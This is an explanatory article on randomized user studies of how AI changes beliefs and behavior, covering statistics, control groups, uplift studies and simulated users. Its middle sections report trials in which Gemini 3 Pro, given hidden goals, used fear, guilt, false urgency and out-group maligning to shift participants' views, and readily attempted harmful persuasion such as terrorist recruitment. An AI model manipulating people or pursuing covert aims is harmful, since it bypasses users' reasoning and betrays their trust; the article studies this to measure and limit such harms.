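# Randomized user studies of how AI changes beliefs, decisions and behavior

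## What a randomized user study of AI is

A randomized user study of AI (a trial, for short) is an experiment in which researchers assign people by chance to different AI conditions, then compare what the groups believe, decide or do. An AI condition is the exact system a group uses: the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions normally hidden from the user), the interface, and whatever the researchers tell the participant. The method comes from medicine, where researchers assign patients by chance to a drug or a placebo. Researchers can use it to test, for example, whether a chatbot changes voters' minds or helps a novice through a dangerous laboratory task.

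In a hypothetical trial, a thousand people rate the proposal "City buses should be free" from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). A computer then randomly splits them in half. One half chats for ten minutes with an AI instructed to argue for free buses. The other half, the control group, chats with the same AI about holiday plans. Everyone then rates the proposal again.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
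| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI argues for free buses | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| AI talks about holidays | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The effect of the persuasive chat is the 6-point gap between the two groups at the end. This example simplifies the design of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which British adults rated political statements before and after talking to a language model.

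### Why the group difference is a causal effect

Each participant has two possible final ratings: the one they would give after the persuasive chat, Y(1), and the one they would give after the holiday chat, Y(0). The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect because each person has only one of the two chats, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average effect. The assignment doesn't depend on age, politics, mood or any unmeasured trait, so on average the two groups are alike in all of them. The holiday group's average final rating therefore estimates what the persuasion group's average would have been without the persuasion.

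Randomized groups are alike on average, but they can still differ by chance. In a trial of twenty people, one half could easily contain most of the bus commuters. These differences are usually smaller in larger groups, and researchers can also limit them through the study's design. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) sorted 3,160 people into 158 blocks of 20 with similar prior opinions and usage habits, then randomized within each block.

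This reasoning also assumes that the treatment stays the same throughout the study and that the control group doesn't get it another way. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 16 experts who run such studies, reports that AI makes both harder to ensure. A company may update the model halfway through, and AI tools are now so common that control participants may use one anyway. Researchers normally compare the groups as assigned, whether or not participants actually used the AI, to estimate the intent-to-treat effect.

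Random assignment makes the groups in a study similar to each other, but it doesn't make them representative of the public, which is the purpose of random sampling. Velez and colleagues invited almost five million registered voters in three American states to recruit 3,160 participants. About 52% of the participants were Democrats, compared with 39% of the voters in the states' voter files.

### Why a before-and-after change is not enough

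Without the holiday group, the researchers would see only the top row of the table and credit the AI with all 8 points. But people who had talked about beaches also moved by 2 points, so 2 of the 8 came from something else. Answers can also change because the first question made people think about the issue, because a bus strike was in the news that week, or because some participants guessed what the researchers hoped for and gave that answer. Regression to the mean is a less obvious cause. If researchers invite only people who rated free buses below 20, some of those people gave an unusually low answer that day, and their second answers will tend to be higher even without a chat.

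In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), most of the 4,088 American participants discussed policy proposals with one of six language models, while a comparison group of about a quarter talked to the model about travel. Six of the twelve policy topics concerned chatbots, so even a conversation about travel could have taught people something relevant to those topics.

The travel group also changed how one result should be interpreted. Participants' opinions were further apart after the policy discussions than before, with p < 0.01 for the before-and-after test. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect and every other assumption of the test held.) But the comparison with the travel group gave p = 0.07. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the trial did not establish that the discussions caused this increase, though it did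 not rule that out.

Some researchers test each group against its own starting point and declare an effect when the AI group has changed significantly and the control group has not. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, showed that with two groups this kind of procedure can give a false positive up to half the time. For example, if both groups drift upward equally, by an amount that each test has an even chance of detecting, the chance that exactly one test comes out significant is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½, or one half, even though the AI had no effect.

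### Reading the size of an effect

Papers report effects in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the bus ratings have an SD of 25, an effect of 6 points is 6/25, or 0.24 SD. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, the average person in the persuasion group would score higher than about 59% of the control group. Expressing effects in SDs makes it possible to compare trials that use different scales, but the result depends on who takes part. Among people whose ratings have an SD of only 12, the same 6 points would be 0.5 SD.

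Percentage points compare shares of people. If 46% of the control group and 54% of the persuasion group end up in favor of free buses, the effect is 8 percentage points. That is also a 17% increase in the number of supporters, and news stories may report that figure instead. But Hackenburg and colleagues, like some other researchers, use "percentage points" for movement along a 0–100 rating scale. A 9-point effect on such a scale means that the average rating moved by 9, not that 9 in every 100 people changed sides.

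Velez and colleagues report one result in three ways. A single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the participant's view of universal basic income moved opinions by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on the five-point answer scale. When the researchers treated one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote, the shift was 21 percentage points. A modest average shift can change many votes if many people start close to the cutoff between yes and no.

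The odds ratio is the unit that misleads most often. Suppose 20% of the control group signs a petition and 30% of the AI group does. The odds of signing are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the control group and 30 to 70, or 0.43, in the AI group, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. But the AI group was only 1.5 times as likely to sign (30/20). The gap widens as the outcome gets more common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a drug trial in which 85% of treated patients survive and 70% of the others do. The odds ratio is 2.4, but treated patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive.

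A reader who knows the control group's share, p, can convert an odds ratio (OR) from a simple two-group comparison:

times as likely = OR / (1 − p + p × OR)

If 20% of the control group signs, an odds ratio of 1.71 means that about 30% of the treated group signs, or 1.5 times the control group's share. If only 1% of the control group signs, the same odds ratio means a rise to about 1.7%. The same odds ratio can therefore mean ten extra signatures per hundred people or fewer than one, and readers can't tell which without knowing the control group's share.

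### What a confidence interval says

The 6-point effect is an estimate, and another random split of the same people would have given a somewhat different one. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies between such splits. With 500 people in each group and an SD of 25, it is 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 2.9 to 9.1 points. This is roughly the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well.

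Over many valid studies, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. Any single interval, such as 2.9 to 9.1, either contains it or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists it as a common error to say that the true effect has a 95% chance of lying between two such numbers. The studies must be valid because the calculation accounts only for chance. If annoyed participants quit the persuasive chat and contented ones stay, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true effect.

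With 50 people per group, the same 6-point estimate would have an interval from −3.8 to 15.8. That result is compatible with an effect of 15 points as well as with zero, though people often read it as "no effect". A trial this small has little power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect of moderate size.

Although the effect is a comparison of final ratings, participants also rate the proposal beforehand because this narrows the interval. Much of the spread in the final ratings comes from opinions people already held, and researchers can use the initial ratings to subtract that part statistically. If the initial and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the interval for the large trial shrinks to about 4.1 to 7.9 with no extra participants.

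### What other methods can answer

Most testing of AI models involves no trial. A benchmark scores a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts or questions, which shows what the model writes and how it compares with other models. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and a success proves that somebody can get the bad output. Both methods test only the output. Red-teaming often involves a person at the keyboard, but that person plays the attacker, and nobody measures how the conversation changed them. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this limit with a tester who finds manipulative language in a reply but still does not know whether it influenced the user's decision.

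Surveys can show who uses AI, what they use it for, and how they feel about it, but they are weak evidence of how AI affects people. People who ask a chatbot how to vote probably differ from people who don't in ways that also affect their votes. People can also be wrong about what changed their minds. In the trial by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, but this figure measures only what they believed about the conversation's effect.

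Chat logs, the stored conversations of real users, are the best evidence of what people do with AI when no researcher has given them a task. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of 250,000 American conversations from late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These figures show how often opportunities for political influence arise, but the logs don't record whether anyone voted differently afterwards.

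A trial measures how much the AI changed people compared with a stated alternative, which these methods do not measure. The result applies to the models, topics and participants in the trial. Researchers still need the logs to find out how often such conversations happen outside it.

### Influence trials and uplift studies

Trials of AI serve two purposes that are easy to confuse because they use the same statistics. An influence trial measures how AI affects people, including whether they adopt its opinion, follow its advice, or sign what it asks them to sign. An uplift study, as Paskov and colleagues define it, measures how far access to a language model changes people's performance on a task, relative to what they would have managed otherwise. Researchers have run uplift studies on programming, legal work and customer service, and on whether a model helps people with the steps toward a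 biological weapon. Participants in the weapons studies stand in for attackers, while participants in an influence trial are more like the targets.

Uplift studies also tend to be smaller than online influence trials. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, while online influence trials commonly have thousands. Part of the reason must be that people who can take on a laboratory protocol or a software project are hard to find and expensive to keep, while a ten-minute chat about politics needs no special skill.

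*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The British government's AI safety institute has reserved it for help to bad actors, the research organization RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no people involved. The word can also mislead because it suggests a gain, and some uplift studies find none.

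Some trials can be classed as studies of either uplift or influence. When a doctor makes a diagnosis with AI advice, researchers can measure whether the diagnosis improved (uplift) or whether the doctor followed the advice (influence). A doctor who follows every suggestion will do well or badly depending on the quality of the model's advice, so these trials usually need both measures.

### A short history

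Experiments on persuasion and advice-taking predate chatbots. Psychologists were running persuasion experiments by the mid-twentieth century, and in 1959 Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments and surveys gave different results on attitude change. Political scientists have also run persuasion trials outside the laboratory, such as David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's 2016 trial of door-to-door canvassing. In advice-taking experiments, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may revise their own. In later versions, the advice came from an algorithm. In 2022, Sacha Altay and colleagues published work on a chatbot that supplied counterarguments.

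Trials with large language models soon followed. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Also in 2023, in an early uplift study, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals ChatGPT for writing tasks. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested conversations with AI about conspiracy theories, and Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages tailored to the reader. OpenAI ran an uplift study on biological threats that year.

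The trials of 2025 and 2026 are larger or closer to ordinary life than earlier ones. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models with 76,977 people. Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots from several companies with a human advocate on video. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real petitions. Other researchers tested manipulation by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform and followed its users for eight weeks of everyday use. By November 2026, there were enough trials just on how AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs for Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg to publish a continuously updated review of them, the AI Trials Observatory.

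## Deciding whether testing model outputs is enough

Output-only tests, such as benchmarks and red-teaming, are cheaper and faster than trials, so researchers should first check whether one would answer their question. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind combined the two methods in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro model try to influence people, counted how often it used manipulative tactics, and recorded what 10,101 participants believed and did.

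### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm it can do. The attempt itself is a process harm because it disrespects the person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

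If a chatbot falsely tells someone that a discount on sleeping tablets ends tonight, that is process harm even if the person ignores it. If they buy tablets they don't need as a result, there is also outcome harm. Testing only the chatbot's outputs can detect the process harm but not the outcome harm.

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so evidence about a model's wording is only part of what is needed to show that a practice is banned.

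### How the trial worked

The researchers ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they said which of two supplements they preferred.

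A random draw then put each person in one of three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate.** The participant chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Its system prompt gave it a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and told it to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Covert goal only.** The participant had the same kind of chat with a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics. The prompt also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
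- **Flip cards.** The participant turned over cards with short written arguments and had no contact with an AI.

Everyone then gave a second rating. If the arguments from the AI or the cards opposed a participant's first opinion, the researchers checked whether the opinion flipped to the other side of 50. If the arguments supported it, they checked whether the opinion strengthened by at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80 to count.

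Participants also faced two decisions. One was a commitment in principle: signing a petition, or agreeing to talk to a financial or health adviser. The other involved money. They could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra payment on their chosen investment, or give up some of the bonus for a trial supply of the supplement. (The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements.)

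The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. The odds ratio against the flip cards is in brackets, and a dagger means the difference from the cards was still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: opinion strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39)† | 56% (1.46)† |
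| Policy: opinion flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83)† | 49% (2.10)† |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25)† | 40% (1.34)† |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53)† | 49% (4.76)† |
| Finance: preference flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05)† | 65% (3.44)† |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% (1.38)† | 62% (1.52)† |
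| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73)† | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42)† |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for supplement | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

In policy and finance, people who talked to the AI changed their opinions more often than people who read the cards. The effects on behavior were smaller. The largest odds ratio, 4.76 (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 6.21), corresponds to 49% of people against 17%, or just under three times as many. Results also differed between countries, mostly between India and the other two.

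### More manipulative replies, similar outcomes

The researchers used a language model to check Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (attributing bad traits to an out-group or blaming it unfairly). At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the prompt gave it only the covert goal.

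Despite the gap between those two figures, the two AI conditions were 1, 3, 2 and 0 percentage points apart on the four policy outcomes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Someone who saw only the two figures would probably have expected the first model to change far more minds.

The trial rules out a very large gain from the extra manipulation, but not a moderate one. For strengthened opinions, the 95% confidence interval on the difference runs from about −4 to +6 points. For flipped opinions, an advantage of 9 points would still fit the data.

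The two AI conditions did differ on three of the eight outcomes in finance and health, and each time the model instructed to manipulate moved more people. In finance it strengthened 49% of preferences, compared with 42% in the other condition. In health it strengthened 59%, compared with 50%, and flipped 55%, compared with 41%. The study can't show whether manipulative cues caused these differences, because the researchers counted cues only in policy conversations, the only ones on which they had checked their automatic judge.

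Another possible explanation for the health result is that the longer manipulation instructions simply produced a better conversation. On a five-point scale, participants rated the covert-goal model's knowledge of health at 2.78 and its helpfulness at 2.71, compared with 3.32 and 3.16 for the model with manipulation instructions. In policy and finance, both versions scored about 4. The covert-goal model also strengthened fewer health preferences than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health made its replies dull and repetitive.

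In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. No cue was significantly linked to behavior in these conversations.

These correlations don't show that appeals to fear backfire or that maligning works, because nobody assigned the cues at random. The model may appeal to fear more when a participant is already resisting. Stubborn participants would then see more of these appeals and change their minds less, even if the appeals made each of them slightly more likely to be persuaded.

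The cue counts also contain errors. The automatic judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline replies. Given that disagreement, the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower than 30.3%. Errors in the judge's labels are less likely to have created a threefold gap between two sets of conversations on the same topics.

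### What the flip cards can and cannot show

The flip cards were also designed to persuade. In the policy studies, all six cards argued for the side the researchers had assigned. In finance, three cards praised the promoted fund and three criticized the other one, and the health cards did the same with reviews of supplements. An odds ratio of 1 therefore means that the AI did as well as the one-sided cards, not that it had no effect. No group had an unrelated chat or nothing at all, so we can't tell from the trial how many people would have changed their answer anyway.

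The cards' effect also varied by domain. They strengthened 58% of preferences in health but only 17% in finance. The framing may partly explain the difference, since the health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group while the finance cards gave the views of analysts.

This affects one of the trial's most prominent findings. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's public summary, King (2026) wrote that the AI was least effective on health. That is correct when the AI is compared with the cards, but the model with manipulation instructions strengthened 59% of preferences in health and 49% in finance. Its odds ratio was far lower in health (1.04 against 4.76) because the health cards were much more persuasive than the finance cards. The raw percentages don't rank the subjects fairly either, since people may hold weaker views about two unfamiliar supplements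 than about money, so the trial doesn't settle which subject leaves people most open to AI influence.

A chatbot also differs from a set of cards in much more than manipulation, since it answers questions, responds to objections, and can keep someone thinking about a subject for longer. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investment task. The advantage over the cards is therefore an effect of the whole AI condition, including any honest explanation the chatbot gave.

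Comparing the two AI conditions removes the difference between chat and cards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the manipulative cues, because only the covert-goal prompt, as the researchers describe it, told the model not to deceive. The covert-goal condition also contained cues, at a rate of 8.8% per reply, compared with 30.3% in the other AI condition. If cues occurred independently across five replies, at least one would appear in 37% of covert-goal conversations and 84% of the others. In practice cues probably cluster, which would lower both figures. The trial therefore compared more manipulation with less, and a clean test of the cues would need a third chat condition with almost none.

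Google had seen a similar pattern in a smaller study of 610 people. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study found no significant difference in how well the two models changed beliefs or behavior. Google relied mainly on the results from human participants when it judged the risk.

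Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, objected that the study was too small for this comparison. The estimated odds of flipping someone's opinion more than doubled from the old model to the new one, but the error bars covered almost the whole chart. They concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was probably the more persuasive model. The estimates do point that way, but the intervals are so wide that they are only weak evidence for it, and equally weak evidence that the two models were alike, so the trial was too small to show that the output measure is irrelevant.

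### Predicting belief change from a transcript

A better reading of the same transcripts might predict who changes their mind, even if counting cues is a poor guide. To test this, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called PUPPET, described in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conditions the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging emotional dependence or unnecessary spending, and in others it had a hidden benign aim or none. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

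The researchers first applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, which produced nine scores for each conversation. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, correlated significantly with the size of the belief change. Its correlation was 0.137, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The test was hard for the detectors because the size of a change includes movement away from the AI's position and ordinary inconsistency in how people use a slider. Still, using these scores to pick out the conversations that changed people most would have worked little better than chance.

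Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change were much higher, ranging from 0.38 to 0.46. Part of that may be due to regression to the mean, which a model can predict from the first rating alone.

The typical error (root mean square) was 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone, without using the transcripts, would have produced errors of about the same size.

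To replace a trial, a model would have to predict the average change correctly. Here the models' predictions disagreed, and a researcher without the human data couldn't have known which to trust. Beliefs rose by 3.3 points on average, while the predicted averages ranged from 1.7 to 6.1. According to the abstract, models systematically underestimate belief change, but in the detailed results GPT-4o predicted too little, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted too much. DeepSeek-V3.1 predicted 3.2, which was almost exactly right, but only 2.1 when it also received the participant's personal profile.

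All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may predict better. Repeating this test would show whether they do. Ideally, the new test would check whether a model can predict the difference between randomized groups.

### Simulated users

Researchers also use language models to play the human side of the conversation. A simulated user can draw out the behavior of the model under test or stand in for a participant whose opinion might change.

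Akbulut and colleagues tried the first use by having a language model play participants with different levels of expertise and resistance, then counting manipulative cues in Gemini's replies. When the prompt told Gemini to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants contained such cues, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. When Gemini had only a covert goal, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%. In a control version, where Gemini was told only to help the user decide, 1.9% of replies contained cues.

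The simulation ranked the conditions correctly, but its cue rates were more than twice those with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues think the rates differed because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. The instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers could prompt the model more aggressively when no person would read the replies. Either way, a cue rate from simulated conversations isn't an estimate of what users will see.

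Studies of ordinary assistance show similar distortions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A test with simulated users could therefore miss problems that affect some groups more than others.

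The evidence is worse for the second use, where a simulated user's change of mind replaces a real person's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed it. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not, and asked eight models to play the poster.

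The models were wrong on 41% to 46% of replies, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored best, so the use of older models doesn't fully explain the failure. The forum's marks are imperfect, since posters may change their minds without saying so. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so averaging several of them would probably preserve their shared error.

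The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. In research on manipulation, simulated users with this bias would make a model that plays on guilt or fear look less effective than it is. But only 1% of the replies relied on emotion alone, so there is little evidence on purely emotional appeals.

Matching the simulation more closely to the person doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), researchers built a persona for each study participant and showed the model exactly the information that person had seen, but the model still struggled to simulate how participants updated their beliefs.

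Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that ordinary simulated users changed their beliefs more in response to a deliberately useless persuader than to GPT-5. The useless persuader repeated one sentence every turn, saying that the claim was true (or false). In one case, a simulated user's belief rose from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 after this repetition, but stayed at 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments.

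When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the repeated sentence came first with one kind of simulated user, second with another, and last with a third that tracked its beliefs in an explicit probability model. The third kind looks more sensible, but the evidence that it resembles people is limited. Another language model judged how human it seemed, and it reproduced people's actual belief changes only slightly better than the others did. The study's human participants talked only to GPT-5, so the study didn't test how they would respond to the repeated sentence. The safest conclusion is that the choice of simulator can change which persuader ranks first.

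### When an output-only test is enough

For some questions, researchers only need to measure the model's output. Kowal and colleagues asked models to attempt persuasion that no reasonable person would want, including recruitment to terrorism, and counted how often they tried. Gemini 3 Pro attempted almost every request, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful ones. Adding human participants would not have made these figures more informative. Kowal and colleagues also point out that researchers can't ethically test on people whether such arguments work.

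Even this kind of result applies only to the AI condition that produced it. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on harmful topics about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% of the time at its high one. A model that refuses the usual prompt can't persuade anyone in response to it, but the model might not refuse a different prompt.

A low count of manipulative cues is much less reassuring than a refusal, because arguments that look honest can still strongly influence people's decisions, for better or worse. In the finance studies, the model given only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive flipped 62% of opposing preferences, compared with 35% for the cards.

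Researchers should use an output-only test to find out whether a model will attempt something, and a trial to find out whether the attempt affects people. Simulated users can help find bad behavior and prepare a trial, but their changes of mind aren't evidence about people unless researchers have checked them against those of real people in a similar setting.

| Question | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
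| Will the model argue for terrorist recruitment if someone asks? | Output-only test |
| Does the new version appeal to fear more often than the old one? | Output-only test, with the same prompts and users for both versions |
| Does the new version change more minds than the old one? | Trial that assigns people to one version or the other |
| Would removing appeals to fear make the model less persuasive? | Trial of the model with and without them |
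| Which of 200 system prompts should go into a trial? | Several different simulators, then a small pilot with people |

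## Choosing the AI condition and what to compare it with

The effect of an AI is measured as a difference from a control condition, so the same AI can have different effects depending on the control. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a study in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. The conversation lowered belief by 13 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, but by only 3 points compared with reading one message from the AI.

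### The main kinds of control

The simplest control group has no contact with an AI and only answers the questions. The difference between the groups then reflects the whole AI session, including the AI's arguments, the extra time spent thinking about the topic, and any wish to please the researchers.

An unrelated chat gives both groups the same interface and the experience of talking to an AI, so the difference comes from discussing the topic. The unrelated topic can have an effect of its own, so Costello and colleagues randomly gave each control participant one of three: the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs. (The medical system is a less neutral choice than cats if someone's theory is about vaccines.)

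Comparing an AI conversation with a static text shows whether conversation adds anything to reading. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. But the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people who talked to the AI probably also saw far more arguments. Researchers could match the content by giving each reader the transcript of another participant's conversation, though its arguments would then answer someone else's objections. A static text can also persuade people by itself, as Google DeepMind's flip cards did.

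Web search is a common control in uplift studies because it represents the tools people already have, but those tools change. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that studies of the coding assistant Copilot compare it with software that already completed lines of code. Many search engines now also show an AI-written answer above the results, so people in a search group may see AI output even if they all follow the rules.

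A human persuader is the natural comparison when the concern is that AI will replace campaigners or scammers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than experts in typed conversation. But a model can write a long reply full of facts in seconds, which no person can do. To compare the quality of the arguments alone, researchers would have to limit the model's speed and message length.

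The last option is to compare with the unmodified assistant, which measures what a new system prompt or extra training adds but can hide a large effect that both versions share. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, belief fell by 11.6 points, compared with 10.9 when it tried to persuade. A trial with only those two groups would have found no effect of the persuasion prompt, and a reader might have wrongly concluded that the AI didn't change anyone's mind.

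| Control group gets | The difference estimates | What it leaves mixed together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Effect of the whole AI session | Arguments, time spent on the topic, guesses about the study's purpose |
| Unrelated chat | Effect of discussing this topic with this AI | Facts, tone, tailoring, back-and-forth |
| Static text | What conversation adds to reading | Back-and-forth, length and tailoring, unless the text matches them |
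| Web search | What AI adds to existing tools | Speed, choice of information, skill at searching |
| Human persuader | AI's advantage over people of that skill | Arguments, speed, length, attitudes to AI |
| Unmodified assistant | Effect of the new prompt or training | Everything the modification changed |

### Isolating an ingredient

To learn what one ingredient contributes, researchers assign that ingredient at random and keep the rest of the AI condition the same. A factorial design does this for several ingredients at once. In this invented example, a model either does or doesn't receive an instruction to use facts, and either does or doesn't receive personal data about the participant:

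| Average opinion change | No personal data | Personal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction to use facts | 6 | 7 |
| Instruction to use facts | 9 | 10 |

The instruction adds 3 points in both columns, and the data add 1 point in both rows. Every participant helps estimate both effects, so answering two questions takes only slightly more participants than answering one. The design can also reveal an interaction, where one ingredient changes the effect of another. If the bottom-right figure were 14, the instruction would add 7 points with personal data and 3 without, an interaction of 4 points.

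*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) describes a trial with twelve conditions. Participants debated either a person or GPT-4, the opponent either had personal data about them or didn't, and opinions on the topic were weak, moderate or strong. In debates where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data beat the human opponents 64.4% of the time. That figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people without the data, so researchers have to compare GPT-4 with and without the data to measure how much the data helped.

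An ablation design gives one group the full treatment and removes a different ingredient in each of the other groups. Testing seven ingredients this way takes 8 groups, while a full factorial design would take 128. But ablation can miss ingredients that substitute for each other. If friendliness and good evidence can each persuade people alone, removing either one will change little, and both will look unimportant.

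### The levers of political persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized several features of the AI condition in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They used 19 models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain, some of whom took part in more than one experiment.

**Model scale** is the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. Each tenfold increase was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). Researchers can randomly assign people to a large or small model, but commercial models also differ in post-training, the later training that shapes how they behave. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave a set of open models identical post-training, and among those a tenfold increase was associated with 1.8 more points. Among models that kept their developers' post-training, the estimate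 was 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9).

Post-training could matter more than scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers estimated to be the same size. Their fitted line predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computation. Something OpenAI changed between the two versions made a difference, but the comparison doesn't identify what it was.

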